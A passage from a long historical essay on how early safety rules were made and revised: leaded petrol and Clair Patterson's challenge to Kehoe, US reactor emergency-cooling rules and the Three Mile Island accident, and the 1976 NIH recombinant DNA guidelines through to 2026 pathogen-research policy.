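Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, made the first serious challenge to Kehoe. While measuring the age of the Earth, he found that stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out. In a 1965 article, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, he argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were merely typical of people living in a polluted world. He estimated that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as people did before industry.

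Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended publishing it, so that readers could see its faults. By Patterson's account, people from the Ethyl company then offered him research money, hoping for favourable results. After he refused, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him.

Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that motorists or traffic policemen had been taking in more lead from the air since 1937. Patterson answered that city residents had about 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, compared with 0.11 elsewhere, and that harm increases gradually with the dose, so counting only severe cases would miss most of the harm. His figure for city residents is roughly 17 micrograms per decilitre. American health officials today follow up any young child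 with 3.5 or more.

In a study published in 1979, Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth, which store lead, from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The average IQ was about 4.5 points lower in the high-lead group, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the parents' education. Teachers, who did not know the results, also rated children with more lead as more distractible. The study showed that low exposure was harmful, but it did not show how much of the harm came from cars, because the lead could have come from old paint as well as petrol.

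By then the government had begun to remove lead from petrol, at first largely to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and carmakers met the new standards by fitting converters from the 1975 model year. Lead coats the metal inside a converter and ruins it, so in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol. Later that year it issued a separate schedule for reducing lead on health grounds, which the Ethyl company fought in court until it lost in 1976. Kovarik dates the end of American leaded petrol to 1986, when a much stricter EPA limit took effect, although a complete ban for road vehicles came only in 1996.

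Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37 per cent in those four years, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. This is some of the best evidence that cars had been a major source of exposure, since lead paint in old houses disappeared much more slowly.

*Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children, and that lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, and nearly 6 for those born in the late 1960s. The total is approximate because it includes lead from paint and water pipes, and because the researchers had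 to infer blood levels in the earlier decades from petrol sales. Still, even a small fraction of it would far outweigh the harm in the factories. No doctor could have diagnosed the loss in a single patient, because nobody can tell that a particular child would otherwise have scored three points higher.

Other countries took longer to act. Algeria's filling stations sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, 98 years after the first sales in Ohio. Many small aircraft were still using leaded fuel.

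## Reactor safety rules before Three Mile Island

In the early 1970s, the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had far more power over American nuclear reactors than the Public Health Service had over leaded petrol. It could refuse a plant a licence and change its own safety rules without waiting for Congress. Its cooling rules concentrated on one accident, the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying water to or from the reactor. No commercial plant has ever had such a break. The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, involved a much smaller leak through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling.

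### How a reactor stays cool

The reactor at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, the most common type. The fuel in these reactors is uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, made mostly of zirconium. Water flows past the tubes and carries away their heat. A pressure nearly 150 times that of the atmosphere keeps the water liquid at about 300°C. This water heats a separate supply, which turns to steam and drives the turbine.

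A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure. It holds water at the bottom and steam at the top, and the steam acts as a cushion because it is much easier to compress than water.

Operators can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. This heat is about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown and still around 1 per cent a few hours later, which is enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it.

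In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from the reactor's cooling system faster than the normal supply can replace it, and emergency pumps and tanks have to keep the fuel covered. Engineers designing a plant must assume that certain accidents, called design-basis accidents, will happen and show that the plant could withstand them. Regulators chose very severe ones because they expected a plant that could survive the worst pipe break to survive any smaller one. But the plant might not survive a smaller break if operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency water.

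### The largest pipe

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 government study, which estimated that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage if the emergency cooling and the building around the reactor also failed.

Engineers call the worst pipe failure a double-ended guillotine break, in which the pipe snaps completely in an instant and water pours from both ends. In *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain that when regulators adopted this assumption, engineers knew little about how pipes crack and had almost no experience of running commercial reactors. Weaver and colleagues now want the NRC to drop the requirement, but they consider it a reasonable precaution for its time.

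The AEC issued temporary standards for emergency cooling in June 1971. Small-scale tests in Idaho had raised doubts about whether the emergency water would reach the fuel, and opponents of new plants began to challenge the standards in licensing cases. In January 1972 the AEC opened a single national hearing on emergency cooling. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the critics, list the participants as the AEC's own regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. All members of the hearing board were AEC employees.

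The hearing lasted until July 1973, and the AEC announced its final rule that December. The rule, usually called 10 CFR 50.46, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. It requires companies to calculate what would happen after breaks of different sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. The results have to stay within these limits:

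| What the company calculates | Limit |
|---|---|
| Highest temperature of the cladding | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Cladding that turns to oxide at any point | 17 per cent of its thickness |
| Hydrogen from cladding reacting with water or steam | 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |

The limits exist because zirconium cladding reacts with steam when it is very hot. The reaction gives off more heat, produces hydrogen that can explode, and makes the cladding brittle. Brittle cladding may shatter when cold water reaches it, and the fuel could then fall into a heap that water cannot cool.

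The temperature and oxidation limits are therefore proxies. According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026), their purpose was to keep the fuel in a shape that water could cool. The rule also states that aim as a separate requirement. In 1973, the AEC thought this requirement should be unnecessary if a plant met the numerical limits, but kept it because it was the basic objective. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, recounts this in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in 2026.

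On paper, the rule covered small breaks as well as large ones, but it dealt much less with what people might do. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer who later helped investigate Three Mile Island, describes the usual test of a plant's design in *Supplemental Views*. A company had to assume that one component failed, that the plant lost either its outside or its internal power supply, and that the additional component whose failure would make matters worst also failed. This was a demanding test of the equipment, but Pigford thought regulators had given too little attention to operators' ability to defeat a safety system.

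### Warnings before 1979

While the hearing was under way, the AEC commissioned the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a draft in 1974 and the final version in 1975. The team listed many ways an accident could start, rather than choosing one worst accident. For each, they worked out which safety systems or human actions would have to fail before the fuel melted, and estimated how likely that was.

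Suppose a valve sticks open once in every 100 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the plant's equipment or staff then fail to cope one time in 50, the stuck valve will damage a reactor about once in 5,000 reactor-years. A huge pipe break might be harder to survive, but if it happens only once in 100,000 reactor-years, it cannot cause damage more often than that. The valve is then the bigger risk, even though each incident looks minor.

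WASH-1400 also showed that small breaks were much more likely than the largest break and could have the same consequences, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission). The commission judged from the study's figures that the United States should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within its first 400 reactor-years, a total it had passed by 1979.

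The NRC did not use the study systematically when it reviewed plant designs. In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. But the panel thought the method was valuable and recommended applying it to incidents at working plants.

Such an incident had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that also supplied Three Mile Island. The pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators trusted the rising level and interfered with the emergency cooling. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and since the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, there was no serious damage.

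Several people recognised the danger. The Kemeny Commission found that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned colleagues, more than a year before Three Mile Island, that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure and sent his work to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed the warnings on to the companies running the plants.

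### 28 March 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, reports that the main pump supplying water to make steam failed. Without that water, the plant could not remove heat from the reactor normally. The turbine shut down automatically, and the water around the fuel grew hotter and expanded. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group TMIA, pressure in the pressurizer rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down. Up to this point, the equipment had responded to the pump failure as its designers intended.

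The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, so they did not realize that the reactor was losing water.

The emergency pumps started automatically. The Kemeny Commission concluded that they would have prevented damage to the core, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left them at full flow.

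The operators had no instrument that measured the amount of water around the fuel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, they judged it from the water level in the pressurizer. In most leaks, the level and the pressure would both fall. At Three Mile Island, the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so steam escaped from the space above the water. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the expanding steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore showed a high level while the reactor was running short of water.

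The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because it would then lose the steam cushion that helps control the pressure. To prevent this, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This would have been sensible if the system had contained too much water.

The control room made the mistake harder to discover. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

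By then the water had fallen below the top of the fuel. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and that between 44 and 63 per cent of the zirconium had turned to oxide. The hydrogen limit in the 1974 rule was based on no more than 1 per cent of the cladding reacting. Some of the hydrogen later burned or exploded inside the containment, the thick building around the reactor, but the building held. Engineers who examined the core in the 1980s found that about half of it had melted.

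Very little radioactive material reached the public. About 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while some 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC puts the highest dose to any individual at about 0.1 rem, roughly a third of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year. The Kemeny Commission expected the accident to cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, but they never restarted it.

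### What the investigators disagreed about

In October 1979, the Kemeny Commission concluded that regulators and companies had developed a ["preoccupation" with large breaks](#) and had assumed that smaller accidents needed less study if a plant could handle the biggest one.

The Kemeny Commission thought this overlooked an important difference between large breaks and small leaks. Water escapes so quickly from a large break that only automatic equipment can respond in time. A small leak develops slowly, so people have time to help or to make things worse.

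Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, told the investigators that regulators had thought of the operator as "a force for good". They left operators out of their calculations and believed this was cautious, because they assumed operators could only improve the outcome. The Kemeny Commission concluded that operators and managers were an important safety system, and that the NRC and the industry had not treated them as one. It also warned that companies had come to equate following the regulations with being safe.

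Pigford, a member of the Kemeny Commission, agreed with most of its report but thought it gave a misleading impression of what engineers had known. He wrote that they had already analysed and predicted this type of accident, so the accident gave no new reason to fear nuclear power. He also stressed that the equipment had protected the public despite serious human errors.

The Kemeny Commission argued that the focus on large breaks had left people unprepared for the amount of hydrogen produced at Three Mile Island. Pigford's most specific objection was that an analysis of a break of any size would predict a great deal of hydrogen if operators cut the emergency water as far as they did in the accident. He was probably right, but the official calculations had assumed that the water would keep flowing, so his objection strengthens the case that regulators had neglected the operators.

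Collingridge's dilemma explains little here and does not excuse the regulators, because the evidence existed before the accident but did not reach the people who needed it. Kuran and Sunstein's theory may explain part of this, since the hearing kept public attention on emergency cooling for a year and a half. But the engineers also had a technical reason to concentrate on the largest break, and that reason would have appealed to them even without public alarm.

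The case only partly fits the pattern of a misdirected first rule. The rule covered small breaks, and the emergency pumps could have handled this one. The accident also did little physical harm to anyone, although it was very expensive. The cooling rule does not explain why large breaks have caused no harm, because it deals with what happens after a pipe breaks. Good materials and regular inspections are more likely explanations.

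### Training, control rooms and near misses

After the accident, the NRC required better operator training, including more practice on simulators, and made companies review the design of their control rooms. Plants had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open and how close the reactor's water was to boiling. Companies also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. Under the older procedures, operators had to identify the accident first and then follow the instructions for it.

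Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect plants and share lessons among them. Pigford saw this as evidence that the industry had begun to correct itself before the Kemeny Commission finished its work. But he complained that the NRC had no effective system for evaluating data from working plants.

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, was meant to fill that gap. It applies WASH-1400's method to real incidents, as Lewis's panel had recommended. Analysts start with what went wrong, such as a valve that stuck open, and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and allowed damage to the core. They count an incident as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

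Precursor analysis helps officials recognize a serious warning even when nobody was hurt, which is also the aim of incident reporting for AI. It estimates what would probably have happened with less luck. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse looked minor because the reactor was running at low power and the operators quickly found the stuck-open valve. The method still depends on companies reporting incidents and on somebody acting on the results.

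### The large-break rule in 2026

The rule was still in force in July 2026, and its upper limit was still a break in the largest pipe. The NRC had amended it five times since 1974, but had been slow to correct a weakness in its temperature and oxidation limits. Research that began in 1997 showed that cladding can become brittle even when a plant meets them, partly because the metal absorbs hydrogen during use. NRC staff sent the commissioners a revised rule in 2016. The commissioners returned it for further work in 2024, according to the NRC, which has relied on annual safety assessments in the meantime.

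Others argue that the rule demands too much preparation for large breaks. Weaver and colleagues found no record of a guillotine break in a commercial reactor's cooling system in more than 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. They estimate that protecting against one costs hundreds of millions of dollars over the life of a plant, and recommend no longer requiring designs to assume one. In 1981, Germany stopped using such breaks to calculate the forces on a plant's structures.

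The operating record is strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive. If guillotine breaks happened once in 10,000 reactor-years on average, there would be about a one in seven chance of seeing none in 20,000. Weaver and colleagues therefore also rely on studies of the metal, which show that the tough steel in the main pipes normally cracks slowly and leaks before it breaks, giving operators time to shut down the reactor.

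Pipes outside the reactor's own cooling system burst at Surry in Virginia in 1986 and at Mihama in Japan in 2004, killing nine workers in total. In both cases, flowing water had gradually worn away the pipe wall, and better inspections could have caught the damage.

For years, the NRC has considered treating the largest pipe breaks differently. A 2010 draft would have divided breaks into two groups by size. In pressurized water reactors, the dividing line would have been the largest pipe connected to the main cooling loop, typically 12 to 14 inches across, compared with about 30 inches for the main pipes. In late 2025, the agency issued draft guidance that would let its staff exclude certain breaks from a plant's design-basis accidents if the company could show they were very unlikely (Morgan Lewis, *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches*, 2025).

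On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional rule based on the 2010 draft. Companies that chose it would still have to show that they could cope with a break of the largest pipe, but they could use more realistic assumptions. For example, they would no longer have to assume that the plant lost outside power at the same moment. The NRC says this could let some companies prepare better for smaller, more likely leaks. Others could run their reactors at higher power, which might increase the overall risk, but they would have to show that any increase in risk was acceptably small.

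The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In late October the agency completed a separate rule that lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that this was the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under a 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing. The proposal on large breaks was therefore not yet final.

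## The 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued the first rules for recombinant DNA research. By July 1981 it had exempted most of that research. NIH could relax the rules because the danger its advisers had feared most, an epidemic started by an escaped laboratory bacterium, turned out to be very unlikely. The rules mostly did not cover the dangers that worry biologists today.

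Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Typically they cut a gene out of one organism, splice it into a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial DNA and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread tumour genes. Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

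Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. In the late 1950s it had contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. But nobody had yet tracked their health thoroughly, and the evidence concerned the virus alone, not a bacterium carrying its genes.

By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had spliced together two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the method at a conference that June, someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." In July 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA.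 They also asked NIH to write guidelines, although they had no evidence that such experiments had harmed anyone.

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Berg chose the participants, few of whom knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, exposed this when he asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little.

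Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The evidence was relevant to the main fear, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to think it through.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which made them more determined to reach their own agreement. Berg called the final vote the next day, and only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement. One of them was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions.

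In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) argued that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and advised against a few altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They admitted that their estimates were partly intuitive and that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, so they wanted protection to be strict at first and to change with the evidence. They suggested annual workshops to reassess the risks.

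### Matching the laboratory to the experiment

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and spent most of 1975 turning the statement into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, later joked in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

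The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. One was physical containment, which meant keeping microbes inside the laboratory. Talbot describes its four levels in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

| Level | Main features |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain procedures |
| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory |
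| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

Biological containment meant using microbes that would probably die if they escaped. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used ordinary K-12. At EK2, they used a weakened strain, such as one that needed nutrients rare in nature or one that sunlight and bile would kill. No more than one in 100 million cells was supposed to preserve the added DNA outside laboratory conditions. EK3 required further tests, in animals or other realistic settings, to confirm that the strain was as weak as its makers believed.

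The guidelines then gave each type of experiment a combination of levels. A researcher copying random fragments of monkey DNA, for instance, needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. Fragments from frogs or insects needed less protection, because DNA from animals closely related to humans seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. An animal's kinship to humans was easy to look up, so it served as a proxy for the danger of an unknown piece of DNA, which nobody could measure.

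### Evidence that lowered the estimated risk

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess whether E. coli K-12 could cause an epidemic. They agreed that it was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous microbe. Scientists had grown the strain in laboratories since the 1920s, and it was badly adapted to life in the gut. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the body, overcome its defences and spread to other people, which takes many genes working together. A typical experiment added at most one gene to the thousands K-12 already had.

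Research using recombinant DNA was also reassuring. It showed that many animal genes contain stretches that animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so a bacterium that picks up a random animal gene usually will not make a working protein from it.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the fear more directly. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. They put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. They then checked the animals' blood for antibodies, which would show that the virus had become active. Because mice should have been easy to infect, a negative result would mean more than one in an animal that resisted the virus.

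None of the mice that received these bacteria became infected. In a related experiment, the team used a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, from which a mouse cell could recover one complete copy. Injecting this material infected some mice, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Some critics argued that the researchers had shown a new way for a virus to spread. That was fair in principle, but the experiment also showed that putting the virus's DNA into bacteria made it much less infectious, the opposite of what people had feared. The results supported the Falmouth argument, but they covered only one virus and did not prove that every experiment was safe.

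The team published these results in 1979, eight years after Pollack's phone call. They had needed a P4 laboratory, and opponents sued to stop the study but lost in March 1978. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". This makes Collingridge's dilemma harder, because a strict early rule can delay the research that would show whether the rule is needed.

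### Thirty months to change the rules

By Fredrickson's own account, the guidelines needed revising within six months, but the first revision did not take effect until January 1979. NIH had said that it would revise them often, but "we did not incorporate mechanisms for revision," he wrote.

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a clear process for "timely revision" may have been the major problem from 1976 to 1978, more important than the strictness of the rules. He suggests that without such a process, people could mistake a proposal to change the guidelines for an attempt to break them.

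The guidelines should have been easy to change. Fredrickson had chosen guidelines over regulations, which carry formal legal penalties. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* lists easier revision among the advantages of this choice. NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants, and no law required it to hold hearings before changing them.

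NIH spent almost two years revising the guidelines. The committee started work in January 1977 and published a draft that September. After a two-day hearing in December and more meetings of experts, NIH published a second draft in July 1978. The draft and its supporting documents filled 136 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NIH mailed copies to more than 2,500 people, received 170 replies, and attended another hearing. Meanwhile, environmental campaigners were suing the agency, and members of Congress had introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. NIH had good political reasons to consult widely, but it had to invent the procedure while people were arguing about the rules.

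Britain wrote only minimum rules and let a central committee develop them case by case. American scientists preferred a detailed code, which was more predictable but left officials little room for even small adjustments.

The 1979 version added a revision procedure. Anyone could propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal and invite comments at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee would discuss it in public and vote, and an NIH official would then decide. After adopting this procedure, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months. It also expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

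The 1979 revision exempted the safest experiments and reduced containment for many others. In January 1980 NIH loosened the rules for K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 entirely. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that David Baltimore, an organiser of the Asilomar conference, and Allan Campbell had proposed making the guidelines voluntary in April 1981. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 to simplify the rules but keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

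### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers excluded biological weapons from the discussion. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter. At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate said scientists could remain united in a politically divided world. The Soviet government, which had signed the treaty, was by then building a large secret biological weapons programme.

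The NIH committee considered weapons again in June 1982 and decided not to ban them in the guidelines because the treaty already did. This was a scope exclusion, since the committee knew of the danger and left it to other rules. The legal reasoning was sound, but the treaty had no inspections to catch countries that cheated. A sentence in the NIH guidelines would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme either. The more serious consequence was that guidelines about accidents gave reviewers little reason to ask how someone might misuse a result.

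The committee did extend its work to medicine. In 1980 Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA, and NIH penalised him. A few years later the committee began reviewing proposals for gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into a patient's cells to try to treat a disease. Doctors carried out the first approved gene transfer experiment in 1990.

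In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors had injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a gene he lacked, and his immune system reacted severely. Investigators later found that the trial's leaders had failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The lead researcher had also founded a company with an interest in the technology.

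Fredrickson expected Gelsinger's death to bring stricter rules, especially on researchers' financial interests. He also regretted that NIH's director had tried to abolish the committee in 1996, because it reviewed trials in public while the Food and Drug Administration reviewed them in private. But the committee had discussed Gelsinger's trial in public in 1995, so public discussion alone was not enough to protect him.

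Later experiments on microbes that already cause disease raised the possibility of much greater harm. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic. Critics feared that the virus could escape or that someone could copy the method. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily paused this work, much as Berg and his colleagues had paused theirs in 1974.

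The 1976 approach was poorly suited to work like the H5N1 experiments. Its most useful safeguard was a weak host such as E. coli K-12, but scientists studying how flu spreads need a virus that can spread. One team also did part of the H5N1 work without recombinant DNA, by passing the virus from ferret to ferret and letting it mutate. The guidelines defined what they covered by technique, as the Locomotive Acts did by power source, and both definitions became poor guides to danger.

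Some biologists now also worry about mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, which could let it spread without limit. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government has banned the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is needed yet.

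### American policy up to 2026

The US government responded to the bird flu controversy with policies on risky pathogen research in 2012, 2014 and 2017. In May 2024 it announced a broader policy, prompted by COVID-19 and by concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy did not take effect as planned. On 5 May 2025, the day before its start date, President Trump ordered a revision or replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that officials had missed the deadline.

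The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that is likely to have one of seven results, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously damage society. The definition includes creating mirror organisms. An independent body must review borderline proposals, and researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

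The policy no longer relies on a list of named microbes, so it can cover unfamiliar ones, but researchers have to judge for themselves what counts as dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said its effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy's broad categories could hold back work on infectious disease. As grounds for that concern, Huxiu reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 under the president's order, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects remain suspended until agencies have put the new review system in place.

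The policy also has two gaps. Like the 1976 guidelines, it works mainly through federal grants, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would take a new law. It also allows purely computational research, including the design of new microbes, unless certain foreign institutions are involved. Rice University describes a case that shows why the second gap could matter. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month a user had added such data and put the altered model online.

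Unlike the original guidelines, the policy requires a review at least every four years. NIH is also replacing the guidelines. In August 2026 it published a draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), that would cover all biohazards in biomedical laboratories, including natural microbes that cause human disease, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The public had until 19 October to comment.

### Prudent or too narrow

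Walters defends the original caution. He argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and says the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. Scientists kept using the technique after NIH relaxed the rules, and by 1983 they had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated harm, according to Talbot. The precautions alone therefore don't seem to explain the safety record, and the feared epidemic was probably very unlikely from the start. Learning this was still worth a delay of two or three years, although a working revision procedure would have shortened it.

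Others object to who took part. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises a similar criticism by Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy. She argues that Asilomar reinforced the ideas that only scientific experts should guide such rules and that physical dangers matter most. Scientists were then unprepared for later disputes over genetically modified crops, in which farmers and governments in poorer countries also cared about patents and livelihoods.

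A wider group at Asilomar would not necessarily have written stricter rules. Fredrickson thought the most serious absence was of infection experts, who could have explained much earlier why K-12 was unlikely to start an epidemic. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study them. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The city had asked them only whether the research was safe, so their report cannot show whether a wider group at Asilomar would have brought up weapons.

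## The Communications Decency Act of 1996

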